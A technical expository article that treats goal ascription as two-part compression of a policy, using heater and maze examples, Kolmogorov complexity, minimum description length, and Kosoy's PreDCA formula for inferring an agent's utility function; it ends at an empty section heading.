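# Goal ascription as two-part code compression of a policy

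## Policies, utility functions and codes

Goal ascription means explaining what a system does by attributing a goal to it, as when we say that a heater came on to keep the room warm or that a chess program gave up its queen because it was playing for mate. One approach treats these explanations as data compression. A complete account of what a system would do in every situation is long. Sometimes a short statement of a goal, plus a description of whatever the goal leaves open, is shorter than the full account, and then the goal has captured a regularity in the behaviour. The goal explains nothing if using it makes the account longer.

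The approach takes the concepts of policy and utility function from decision theory, and a way to measure the length of a description in bits from information theory. The statistician Jorma Rissanen based a general principle of inference on description length, and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed a formula of the same form for inferring an agent's utility function.

### Policies and expected utility

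A policy is a rule for what a system does after every possible history of observations and actions. It covers histories that never occur, including those that the system's own choices rule out. An environment gives the probability of every possible next observation after each history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of each full history. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, histories or policies, with higher numbers for better ones. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers over all histories, each weighted by its probability.

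A simple example is a heater controller that acts twice, once in the morning and once in the evening. Each time, it reads the room as cold or warm and then switches the heater on or off. It can face two possible histories in the morning (cold or warm) and eight in the evening, because the morning reading, the morning action and the evening reading each have two possible values. A deterministic policy chooses on or off for each of these ten histories, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies.

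Suppose the environment has a cold morning half the time, and the evening is warm with probability 3/4 if the heater ran in the morning and 1/4 if it did not. The utility function gives 4 points for a warm evening and subtracts 1 each time the heater runs. A policy that always heats in the morning and never in the evening earns an expected 4 × 3/4 − 1 = 2 points, and no policy does better. Leaving the heater off all day earns 1. The thermostat's rule, "on when cold, off when warm", also earns 1, because it wastes fuel in the evening and skips the morning heating on warm days.

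Sixteen policies share the top score of 2. An optimal policy must heat at both morning readings and stay off at the four evening histories that can follow, which fixes six of the ten choices. The other four choices don't affect the score, because they apply only to evenings after a morning without heating, which an optimal policy never reaches.

Much of the technical literature uses a narrower set-up. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe the environment as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and a policy as a map from states to actions. The quantity to maximise is the sum over time of a reward that depends on the state and action. This set-up loses little generality, because a state can include the whole history so far.

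### Some utility function always fits

An observer who knows a system's policy π in full can always construct a utility function that π maximises. Let U_π give a history the value 1 if every action in it is the action π takes at that point, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π produces only histories of value 1, the highest possible value, so π is optimal for U_π. This construction works for any policy, including the thermostat's rule and that of a controller that runs the heater only when the room is already warm.

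A utility function that rewards exactly the given policy is called degenerate. Armstrong and Mindermann use a reward of 1 for the action π takes in the current state and 0 for any other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the same point with a reward of 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for the rest, which also handles policies that randomise. The paper shows that π is the only optimal policy when π does not randomise. This holds if π reaches every state, but two policies that differ only in states they never visit earn the same reward. A utility function that singles out one complete policy in all cases has to score policies directly, with 1 for π and 0 for every other policy. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground and maximises a utility function that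 returns 1 for whatever it actually does.

The constant utility function gives every history the same number, so every policy maximises it. It takes almost no words to state, but it rules out none of the 1,024 heater policies. The degenerate function, at the opposite extreme, singles out one policy but contains a full copy of it.

Rewards attached to single steps can make any policy optimal, but they cannot produce every ranking of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example with two states and two actions, where each action leads to the state of the same number and each step of delay halves a reward's value. There are four policies without randomness: always 0, always 1, stay put, and switch. Of the twelve strict rankings that place "always 0" below "always 1", only six come from any reward function. The visit counts impose a linear constraint on the policies'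 values: twice the value of "always 0" plus twice the value of "always 1" equals three times the value of "stay put" plus the value of "switch". No reward function can therefore rank both "always 0" and "always 1" above both "stay put" and "switch". So it matters whether a theory of goals admits any function on policies or only sums of rewards. Under either choice, though, merely claiming that a system maximises some utility function rules out no policy, because every policy is optimal for some function.

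The natural objection to U_π is that it is circular, because stating it requires stating π. To turn this objection into a measure, we need a way to count how much information a statement contains.

### Codes and probabilities

A code maps objects to strings of 0s and 1s from which a reader can recover them. In a prefix-free code, often called a "prefix code", no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald gives a three-letter example in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11 is prefix-free, but changing c to 01 breaks this property because c's codeword then begins with a's. The string 010 could then mean either ab or ca. With a prefix-free code, the reader always knows where one codeword ends and the next begins without needing commas, and a two-part description depends on this.

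Short codewords are a scarce resource, and the Kraft inequality gives the exact budget. If l(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix-free code satisfies

Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all objects x. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) is almost a picture. Read a codeword as the opening binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The codeword 10 then covers all numbers that start 0.10, which is the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword of length l covers an interval of width 2^(−l). If neither of two codewords begins the other, their intervals do not overlap, so all the widths together cannot exceed 1. The converse holds too. For any list of lengths within the budget, cut intervals of the matching widths off the left end of the line, widest first, and each piece corresponds to a codeword.

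Probabilities satisfy the same limit, since they also sum to 1. Given a probability distribution P, let the codeword for x have length l(x) equal to −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. Then 2^(−l(x)) is at most P(x), so the sum over all x is at most 1, and by the Kraft inequality a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. An event of probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, and one of probability 1/64 gets 6. Conversely, any prefix-free code defines weights 2^(−l(x)) that behave like probabilities, except that they may sum to less than 1. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence to interpret a measure of complexity as a prior, that is, a degree of belief before the evidence. Rounding up adds less than one bit per object, and the rest of the text ignores it wherever it doesn't affect the argument.

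If outcomes are drawn from P, the lengths −log₂ P(x) have the smallest average of any code. But Grünwald stresses that a person can use the code corresponding to P without believing that P, or anything like it, generated the data. This matters for policies, most of which are not drawn from a known distribution.

The budget also means that under any code fixed in advance, most strings of n bits have no short description. Fewer than 2^(m+1) strings have at most m bits, so when m is well below n, only a small share of the 2^n possible strings can have codewords that short. Grünwald puts the chance of shortening a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits at under one in a million. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who has seen the tosses can write a new code that gives that sequence the codeword 1. Such a code is the counterpart of the degenerate utility function. The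 solution in coding is to fix the code before seeing the data, or else to count the length of the code's own description as well.

### The shortest program

The most general code one can fix is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts on a fixed universal machine (a machine that can run any program, given a suitable encoding). The programs must form a prefix-free set, so the Kraft inequality applies to them as well. A string of 2,500 copies of 0001 has a tiny K because a one-line loop prints it. For a typical run of 10,000 coin tosses, no program is much shorter than one that quotes the string.

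K applies to anything one can write as a finite string or compute with a program, including policies and utility functions. For instance, Arbital's *Random utility function* treats a utility function U as a program that maps a description of an outcome to a number. It gives U the probability weight 2^(−K(U)), so each extra bit needed to state a goal halves its weight.

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. If A and B are two universal machines, we can write an interpreter for B's language that runs on A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for B gives a program for A, so K on A exceeds K on B by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument holds with A and B swapped. For long objects, K is therefore close to a property of the object alone.

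The invariance theorem guarantees very little for short objects. Each of the heater's policies needs only 10 bits, while an interpreter can easily take thousands. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be as large as one likes, because a language can be designed to give one hypothesis the codeword 0 and all its rivals enormously long codewords. They call the question of what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem, and it affects any comparison of goals by K.

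A second drawback of K is that no program computes it. Suppose one did. Then another program could run through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K exceeds some large number n. This program consists of a fixed part plus a statement of n, which takes about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits in a simple prefix-free code that Grünwald describes, or 41 bits when n is a million. Once n is large enough, the whole program is far shorter than n bits, yet it prints a string that by assumption no program of n bits or fewer can print. So the supposed program cannot exist. K can still be bounded from above, since K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x. One can therefore prove that a description saves bits by producing it, but one cannot in general prove that no better description exists.

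### Descriptions in two parts

A two-part code encodes a model, then encodes the data using that model. Suppose a 100-bit string alternates 0101… except for five flipped bits. Writing it out literally takes 100 bits.

A 100-bit string that repeats 01 except in five places can be described in two parts. The first part specifies a model, using a stock of patterns agreed beforehand, such as all blocks of one to eight bits, each repeated to fill the string. Stating the block's length takes 3 bits, the block 01 takes 2, and the number of exceptions, which lies between 0 and 100, takes 7. The model is the set of all 100-bit strings that differ from the alternating pattern in exactly five places. The second part gives the actual string's position in an alphabetical list of these 75,287,520 strings, which takes 27 bits. The total is 12 + 27 = 39 bits, 61 fewer than the string itself.

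The saving shrinks as exceptions pile up:

| Flipped bits | Model (pattern and count) | Position in the list | Total | Saved against 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| 5 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 61 |
| 20 | 12 | 69 | 81 | 19 |
| 33 | 12 | 88 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 12 | 97 | 109 | −9 |

With 33 flipped bits, two out of three positions still fit the pattern, but describing it no longer shortens the code. With 50, describing it only makes the code longer.

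Andrei Kolmogorov proposed this form of code for individual strings late in his life. In *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024), the model is a finite set S that contains the string, and the second part of the code is the string's index in S, which takes about log₂|S| bits. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* measures the model by K(S), the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts, so the total length is K(S) + log₂|S|. A large set often has a short description but requires a long index, while the set that contains only the string needs no index but takes as many bits to describe as the string itself. The constant utility function corresponds to the large set, and the degenerate utility function corresponds to the set that contains only the string.

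The model can also be a probability distribution. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) describes a sender who first transmits the distribution of the symbols and then the sequence, using the code for that distribution. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 bits in which about one bit in five is a 1 and there is no other pattern. A code based on that proportion uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 for each 0, or about 7,200 bits for the string, plus about 14 to state how many 1s there are. A set S is the special case in which every member has the same probability, 1/|S|, and so takes log₂|S| bits to encode.

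Even K has this two-part structure. The paper *Meaningful Information* rewrites the shortest program for x as the number of a machine followed by the input on which that machine outputs x. But this split doesn't limit what the first part may be, and Epstein argues that two-part codes need such limits to distinguish models from noise. Patterns with exceptions and polynomials with errors are two restricted classes of models.

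Utility functions might be a third. Writing out one of the heater's policies takes 10 bits. Stating the utility function of warm evenings and fuel first, and adding that the policy is optimal for it, leaves only sixteen candidates, and picking one takes 4 more bits. This saves bits only if the first part takes fewer than 6. The constant utility function takes few bits to state, but it leaves all 1,024 candidates and so saves nothing. A policy that falls short of the top score, as the thermostat's rule does, is not among the sixteen. It remains to be shown whether a utility function can still serve as the first part of a code for a policy, including one that pursues its goal imperfectly.

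## Coding a policy as a utility function plus an index

The thermostat's rule scores 1 on the utility function of warm evenings and fuel, while the best heater policies score 2. To describe the rule by that goal, we need a wider set of candidates than the sixteen optimal policies, and the natural choice is every policy that scores at least as well as the rule. This set contains 592 of the 1,024 heater policies. Picking one out of 592 takes 9.21 bits and picking one out of 1,024 takes 10, so naming the goal shortens the rest of the description by only 0.79 bits, less than even a one-bit statement of the goal would add. The reduction is small because the rule is only average at achieving the goal, with a score equal to the mean over all 1,024 policies.

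So an imperfect policy can have a goal code, but whether the code saves anything depends on how few policies do as well.

### From a baseline to a goal code

A baseline ξ is a probability distribution over policies. Encoding a policy π under ξ, without naming a goal, takes −log₂ ξ(π) bits. The uniform baseline gives each heater policy a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding one takes 10 bits.

Let U be a utility function, and let U(π) be the expected utility of π in an environment that the decoder already knows. The high-scoring set T contains every policy π′ with U(π′) ≥ U(π). Its baseline probability, ξ(T), is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If we discard all policies outside T and divide the remaining probabilities by ξ(T), they sum to 1, and π has probability ξ(π)/ξ(T). By the Kraft inequality, there is a prefix-free code for the members of T in which the codeword for π, called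 its index, has length −log₂[ξ(π)/ξ(T)] bits.

Stating U takes K(U) bits, so the whole goal code takes

K(U) − log₂[ξ(π)/ξ(T)] = K(U) − log₂ ξ(π) + log₂ ξ(T).

With g = −log₂ ξ(T), this becomes

K(U) − log₂ ξ(π) − g.

The middle term is the baseline code length of π, without a utility function. Subtracting the total from it gives the number of bits saved, g − K(U). Since the baseline is the same for every utility function, the utility function that gives the shortest total code maximises g − K(U).

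The quantity g measures how hard it is to match π by chance. A policy drawn at random from the baseline scores at least as well as π with probability 2^(−g), so each extra bit of g halves that probability. An optimal heater policy has g = 6 on the fuel-and-warmth goal, because one policy in 64 is optimal. The thermostat's rule has g = 0.79.

This is a two-part code, a method that *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) credits to Rissanen and Grünwald, among others. U is the model, and the baseline restricted to T is the distribution used to encode the data. The goal captures the regularity, and the index records the policy's mistakes and any choices that don't affect the score.

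The baseline can also be non-uniform. Suppose it treats the heater's ten choices as independent and gives "off" a probability of 3/4 at each. An "on" then takes 2 bits and an "off" takes 0.415. The optimal policy that also chooses "off" at the four evening histories it can never reach has two "ons" and eight "offs", so it takes 7.32 bits. The sixteen optimal policies together have probability (1/4)² × (3/4)⁴, or about 0.02, so g is 5.66 bits and the index takes the other 1.66. The goal gets slightly less credit than under the uniform baseline, because this baseline already partly predicts that the heater will stay off in the evening.

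Since π belongs to its own high-scoring set, ξ(T) lies between ξ(π) and 1, so g lies between 0 and the baseline cost of π. A goal that takes more bits to state than the policy does therefore can't save anything, however well the policy pursues it.

A decoder would read the program for U, compute the expected utility of every policy, collect the members of T, rescale the baseline and then look up the index. It needs the baseline and the environment in advance. It also needs the score of π, because T depends on both U and this cut-off score, which the total above does not include.

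### Twenty junctions

An imperfect policy can still be compressed by a worthwhile amount, as a mouse in a maze shows. The maze has 20 left-right junctions, each with cheese on one side, and the side varies in no regular order. The mouse reaches every junction regardless of its turns at the others, and its policy specifies which way it turns at each. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible policies, and a uniform baseline uses 20 bits to encode each. The decoder has a map of the maze with the cheese marked. The mouse turns toward the cheese at 18 junctions and away from it at two.

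Let U count the pieces of cheese. One policy scores 20, another 20 policies score 19 (one for each place to miss), and 190 score 18 (one for each pair of places). The high-scoring set therefore has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 members, and the index takes log₂ 211 = 7.72 bits. So g is 20 − 7.72 = 12.28 bits, and about one random policy in 4,970 would find at least 18 pieces of cheese.

What remains is the price of the goal. For objects this small, K depends far too much on the choice of universal machine to be of use, so let us assume a short codebook in its place:

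- The codeword 0 stands for the constant utility function.
- The prefix 10, followed by a table of 20 turns, stands for the degenerate utility function of the policy in the table.
- The prefix 11, followed by four bits, stands for one of sixteen goals on an agreed list, one of which is "count the cheese".

This codebook is prefix-free and uses up the Kraft budget exactly. "Count the cheese" costs 6 bits in it. The three ways of describing our mouse then compare as follows:

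| Utility function | Members of T | g | Bits for U | Index cost | Total before the cut-off | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cheese | 211 | 12.28 | 6 | 7.72 | 13.72 | 6.28 |
| Constant | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| Table of the policy | 1 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 22 | −2 |

The constant function rules out no policies, so its one-bit codeword only indicates that no goal follows. The table has the highest possible g, 20 bits, because no other policy does as well on it. But writing it takes 22 bits, 20 for the table and 2 for the prefix, so the full code is 2 bits longer than the baseline. This quantifies the circularity objection to degenerate utility functions. The table could give a shorter code than the baseline only for a policy with some pattern of its own, such as "always left", and only if the codebook had a shorter way to write such tables while the baseline still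 used 20 bits.

The six-bit code length for "count the cheese" is an assumption, and each extra bit reduces the saving by one bit. At 12 bits the saving would be 0.28 bits, and at 13 there would be none. The table also omits some alternatives, including utility functions that count the two misses as part of the goal.

T includes policies that do better than the mouse so that high g always means success at the goal. Once the decoder has the score of 18, it could consider only the 190 policies that score exactly 18, which would shorten the index from 7.72 bits to 7.57. But the code length would then no longer measure how well the mouse pursues cheese. Another 190 policies score exactly 2, so a mouse that avoids the cheese at 18 junctions would get an equally short index, and "count the cheese" would explain its behaviour equally well. When T includes every policy that scores at least as well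 as the one being coded, nearly all policies qualify for the cheese-avoider, so the cheese-avoider's g is almost zero.

### Kosoy's formula

Kosoy reached the same trade-off while working on how an AI could learn what its user wants. Her alignment proposal PreDCA (short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) has the AI work out which agent in the world is its user, infer that agent's utility function and then act to maximise it. For the inference she gives a formula which, in the notation used here, is

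Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / ξ(T).

A utility function is probable if it is simple and if few policies do as well on it as the agent's own. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ Pr[U] = K(U) − g + a constant.

The goal code has length K(U) − g − log₂ ξ(π), and its last term is also the same for every U. The two expressions therefore differ only by a constant, so the most probable goal under Kosoy's formula is the one with the shortest code, provided the code leaves out the cut-off. A goal whose code is one bit shorter than another's is twice as probable. For the mouse, "count the cheese" is about 155 times as probable as the constant function and 311 times as probable as the table.

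*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal that builds on PreDCA, traces g to Definition 1.6 of the article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of agents that reason about which computations the physical world is running. That definition uses a loss function, for which lower is better, so the set in question holds the policies whose expected loss is no higher than the agent's. It takes the loss function as given and uses g to grade the agent's intelligence, whereas the PreDCA formula takes the agent's policy as given and grades utility functions. Only the PreDCA formula needs a complexity penalty, because g could otherwise be inflated by choosing a utility function to suit the agent.

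PreDCA also uses the difference g − K(U) to choose among the many programs that could have produced the behaviour an AI has seen from its user. Kosoy proposes picking the program with the largest difference, as the one most like an agent. In coding terms, this is the program whose policy a goal compresses by the most bits.

The agreement between the formula and the code is some evidence that the formula has the right form, because the code follows from general rules about description length that have nothing to do with agents. Kosoy described the formula as her best guess after a short time thinking. She said she was more confident in the definition of g, and that she would be more confident in the formula if theorems showed that it behaves sensibly.

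Her later work keeps the idea of a difference but changes its terms. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 survey of her research programme, introduces an "Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure" for how far an arbitrary policy is like an agent's. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write it as the largest value, over all pairs of a utility function U and a universal machine M, of

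min K(π′) − K(U, M),

where the minimum runs over the policies π′ that score at least as well as π. The machine M supplies the agent's beliefs about its environment, since different machines make different environments simple and therefore likely. An observer who uses this measure has to pay for the beliefs as well as the goal. The goal code avoids that charge only because it assumes a known environment.

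The other change is to use the simplest policy in the high-scoring set in place of the set's total probability. If the baseline gives each policy π′ the probability 2^(−K(π′)), the simplest member of T contributes 2^(−min K) to ξ(T), so g is at most min K. The gap is wide when T has many members of about equal complexity. If each of the mouse's 211 policies took 20 bits, the minimum would be 20 but g would be 12.28. Counting only the simplest policy also credits the goal with the bits of the index, so the difference is no longer the number of bits a code saves.

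The 2023 measure can also be infinite, as Xu and Rivera note it is for AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. They also note that policies drawn at random get a value near zero. The goal code has no infinite case, because g cannot exceed the policy's own baseline code length. Replying to a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy said that she expects the version based on K to be only a toy model and that a realistic one would also count computing time. In the goal code, that would mean changing the baseline.

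### One bit for one bit

The formula also has a justification that makes no mention of codes. *Finding Goals in the World Model* concerns an AI that plans by searching over actions with a learned model of the world. One component estimates which policy the AI's human operator follows, and another turns that estimate into a probability distribution over the operator's utility function. For this second step the proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. The operator's policy and utility function together determine g. The AI has some noisy evidence about g, for instance the general knowledge that people tend to be good at getting what they want. Bayes' rule then gives

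Pr[U | evidence] ∝ Pr[evidence | g] × 2^(−K(U)).

If the probability of the evidence grows in proportion to 2^g, this is Kosoy's formula.

In the maze, g is at most 20, so we can write that probability as 2^(g − 20). For our mouse and the cheese count, it is 2^(−7.72), or 1/211. In the goal code, the same number is the probability of this policy among the 211 in the high-scoring set. The Bayesian argument assumes the exponential form, while in the code it follows from restricting the baseline to T and using the resulting distribution to write the index.

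The difference matters when we ask how much weight to give competence against simplicity. *Finding Goals in the World Model* treats that weight as adjustable. Its argument is that the right weighting is probably not one to one, and that researchers could find a better one by checking which weighting best identifies the utility functions of simpler test agents. Write the weight as β, so that a goal's score is βg − K(U). The scores for the mouse are then:

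| β | Count the cheese | Constant | Table of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −2.93 | −1 | −17 |
| 1 | 6.28 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 30.84 | −1 | 38 |

"Count the cheese" wins for any β between about 0.41 and 2.07. If β is smaller, the constant function wins and the mouse appears to have no goal. If β is larger, the table wins, and the goal ascribed to the mouse is to do exactly what it does.

The code fixes β at 1. The descriptions of the goal and the index are parts of the same message, so a bit counts equally in either. Lengthening the goal's description by one bit shortens the whole message only if it shortens the index by more than one bit.

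With any β other than 1, a positive score and a saving in bits no longer always coincide. Suppose a policy is chosen by 20 coin tosses. Its table has g = 20 and takes 22 bits, so with β = 1.5 the table scores 30 − 22 = 8. Every policy in the maze would score at least 8, and the score would be higher in a maze with more junctions, since each extra junction adds 1.5 to βg and only 1 to the table's length. Every sequence of coin tosses would then count as having a goal, which defeats the purpose of the complexity penalty. With β = 1, the table scores −2 however long the maze is. With β below 1, some goals that do shorten the description get a negative score.

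This doesn't settle what weight an AI should use to learn a person's values. Finding the shortest description is a different aim from making the best guess about a person, and someone with independent knowledge of how people behave has a reason to use that knowledge. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests that a realistic likelihood would rise quickly with g and then fall past some point, since people are capable but far from perfect. No single value of β produces that shape. A weight of one has the narrower advantage that nobody has to choose it, so an observer cannot tune it to favour a particular goal.

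According to the proposal, the formula should also cope with human irrationality, because a lower g explains a person's lapses better than a utility function full of odd exceptions. In the maze, the mouse's two misses lower g from 20 bits to 12.28. Whether this explains the misses better than writing them into the goal depends on how many bits it would take to state the exceptions.

### The missing cut-off

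Both the code and the formula treat T as something that U determines. But T also depends on how well the policy scores, and a decoder that is still trying to find out which policy the message describes does not have that score. Four policies are enough to show that this is a real gap in the code. Suppose U ranks them with no ties and the baseline is uniform. The best policy has a high-scoring set of one, so its index costs 0 bits. The others have sets of two, three and four, with indexes of 1, 1.58 and 2 bits. The Kraft sum of these lengths is

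1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12,

which is more than twice the budget. No prefix-free code has these lengths. An empty index for the best policy already uses the whole budget, and a decoder that received one could not tell whether the message was over.

The same fault appears if we read the formula as Bayes' rule with the policy as the data. The term ξ(π)/ξ(T) would then have to be the probability of π given U, but these values add up to 25/12 over the four policies instead of 1. The Bayesian network in *Finding Goals in the World Model* avoids the problem by treating evidence about g as the data, but it has to assume how likely that evidence is.

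To turn the expression into a code, we have to add the cut-off to the message. For an optimal policy, the sender can write "the highest score" and the decoder can work out what that score is, which is why the earlier description of an optimal heater policy needed no number for it. For any other policy, the message must state how far down the ranking to go. If we know that people usually do well but not perfectly, the code can give its shortest codewords to cut-offs a little below the top.

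Omitting the cut-off can change the order of the goals, because some goals need more bits for it than others. The constant function gives all policies the same score and needs no cut-off. The cheese count has 21 possible scores, and a utility function that valued each piece of cheese differently could have more than a million. Kosoy's formula has no term for these bits, so it can rank a utility function with fine gradations above a coarser one that has the shorter complete code.

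## Rissanen's model selection applied to goals

Statisticians faced the problem of the missing cut-off long before anyone coded policies. A statistical model usually has parameters, such as the bias of a coin. If we code the data with whichever parameter values fit best, the code lengths break the Kraft inequality, because the decoder doesn't know those values. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, counted the parameters as part of the message. He was working on time series, where the number of digits needed to write down the measurements depends on the model that one assumes produced them. He chose the model that makes the description shortest, which settles both how many parameters the model has and what their values are. This is the principle of minimum description length: choose the model M that minimises

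L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model's description, parameters included, and L(D | M) is the length of the data D when coded with the model's help.

Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a similar method in 1968, now known as minimum message length. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, credit Wallace and Boulton alongside Rissanen with the first and crudest code of this kind. In this code, the sender fits the parameters to the data, rounds them, writes them in a prefix-free code, and then codes the data. Minimum message length is Bayesian, so a short codeword for a model expresses a prior belief that the model is likely, but Rissanen did not require any such belief.

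In a goal code, D is the policy and M is a utility function and a cut-off score. The sender chooses the utility function from a list, like the number of parameters in a time-series model, and fits the cut-off to the policy as a parameter.

### What a parameter costs

A two-part code has to round its parameters, and the best amount of rounding depends on the amount of data. For the string of 10,000 bits in which one bit in five is a 1, stating the exact number of 1s takes about 13.3 bits, but stating the proportion to the nearest hundredth takes only 6.7. The largest possible rounding error, 0.005, adds about 1.1 bits to the 7,200 in the second part, which is less than the 6.6 bits that rounding saves in the first.

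In general, n observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, and stating a number to that precision takes log₂ √n = (1/2) log₂ n bits. Encoding a model's k real-valued parameters therefore takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives this formula, plus a constant that does not grow with n, for a wide range of standard models.

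Rissanen's formula can't be used to calculate how many bits it takes to encode a goal's cut-off. The formula assumes a long run of observations and models that change smoothly with their parameters. But moving a cut-off abruptly makes some policies impossible, and a policy known in full is a single observation (n = 1), for which the formula gives 0 bits.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

Two-part codes also waste codewords. The sender could describe the same string using a proportion of 0.20 or 0.21, so the string has several descriptions when it needs only one. The normalised maximum likelihood code, which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987, gives each possible data set x a single codeword. Let p_θ be the distribution that a family of models assigns to the data when its parameter is θ. The code uses the distribution

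p(x) = max_θ p_θ(x) / Σ_y max_θ p_θ(y),

where the sum runs over all possible data sets y. The numerator is the probability that the best-fitting member of the family gives to x. These best-fit probabilities add up to more than 1, because each data set picks its own favourite θ, and dividing by their sum brings the total back to 1.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice. The best fit to two heads is a coin that always lands heads, which gives that result probability 1, and likewise for two tails. The best fit to one head and one tail, in either order, is a fair coin, which gives that sequence probability 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each codeword is therefore log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits longer than it would be if the decoder had known the best bias in advance. For 10,000 tosses, the sum is about 126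 and the extra length is 7.0 bits, close to the 6.6 that the formula gives without its constant.

This extra length is called regret, and here it is the same for every data set. Barron and colleagues use that fact in a short proof that no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Any other distribution gives some data set a lower probability than this one does, since the probabilities in each sum to 1, and its regret on that data set is therefore larger. The proof makes no assumption about where the data came from.

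Rissanen introduced the term "stochastic complexity" in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, defining it as the fewest bits that can encode a string with the help of a given class of models. The normalised maximum likelihood code makes this definition exact, and Barron and colleagues take the stochastic complexity to be the length of that code.

Grünwald and Roos note that two-part codes have no special status for real-valued parameters, but that giving each model a codeword is still a natural way to choose from a list. For goals, this means still using K(U) bits to encode the utility function and using normalised maximum likelihood for the cut-off.

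### The cost of the cut-off

Suppose U ranks N policies without ties and the baseline is uniform. The family of models is "uniform over the top k policies", with k as its parameter. A policy of rank r has probability 0 if k is less than r, and 1/k otherwise, so the best fit is k = r and gives it probability 1/r. The best-fit probabilities add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which is the harmonic number H_N. For four policies this is 25/12, the same sum that broke the Kraft inequality when the code left out the cut-off. Dividing by it gives probabilities of 12/25, 6/25, 4/25 and 3/25, and code lengths of 1.06, 2.06, 2.64 and 3.06 bits. The baseline uses 2 bits for each, so even if the ranking cost nothing to state, it would shorten the description of only the best policy.

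Where policies tie, the cut-off takes in all of them or none, and the best fit for each is 1 divided by the size of its high-scoring set. Each term of the sum is then the number of policies with a given score, divided by the size of their high-scoring set. For the maze of 20 junctions the sum is

1/1 + 20/21 + 190/211 + 1,140/1,351 + … ≈ 8.05,

so the cut-off costs log₂ 8.05 = 3.01 bits. The complete code for the mouse that finds 18 pieces takes 16.73 bits, and it saves 3.27 bits against the baseline's 20. That is about half the saving that the incomplete code seemed to offer.

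| Utility function | Bits for U | Index cost | Cut-off | Complete code | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cheese | 6 | 7.72 | 3.01 | 16.73 | 3.27 |
| Constant | 1 | 20 | 0 | 21 | −1 |
| Table of the policy | 22 | 0 | 1 | 23 | −3 |

The table needs one bit because it has two possible scores, one for the policy it contains and one for all the others. A simpler method for the cheese count would state the score as one of 21 equally likely values, which takes 4.39 bits and brings the total to 18.11 bits.

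Making the utility function more fine-grained adds few bits to the cut-off. If the function values the pieces of cheese so differently that no two of the 1,048,576 policies tie, the sum is 14.44 and the cut-off takes 3.85 bits, less than one bit more than for the plain cheese count. The increase is small because the decoder needs only the rough size, k, of the high-scoring set. Overstating k by a factor of two makes the index one bit longer, so only about 20 sizes are worth distinguishing.

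A general bound follows for any baseline. List the scores from best to worst, and let P_i be the baseline probability of scoring at least as well as the i-th score on the list. The first term of the sum is 1, and each later term is 1 − P_(i−1)/P_i, which is at most ln(P_i/P_(i−1)). The logarithms add up to ln(1/P_1). If g* is the value of g for an optimal policy, the cut-off therefore costs at most

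log₂(1 + 0.693 g*) bits.

The limit is 3.9 bits for a maze of 20 junctions and 9.4 bits for one of 1,000. Kosoy's formula leaves out the cut-off. This omission can therefore change the order of two goals only if their incomplete codes differ in length by less than the limit. It matters very little for long policies.

The bound fails if there is no optimal policy and the probability of matching a score falls to zero as the score rises. The sum is then infinite, so the code doesn't exist. Grünwald and Roos describe the same problem for most standard models of unbounded data. Their remedy is a luckiness function, which multiplies each p_θ by a weight before the best fit is chosen.

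A luckiness function can also express an expectation of competence. Suppose the weight halves with each piece of cheese missed. The cut-off then takes 0.92 bits for a mouse that misses none, 2.92 for one that misses two and 5.92 for one that misses five. The unweighted code takes 3.01 bits for each. Someone who chooses these weights need not believe that good mice are common. Grünwald and Roos stress that a luckiness function only determines which data will get short codes, and that people may choose it for convenience.

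### One policy or a growing record

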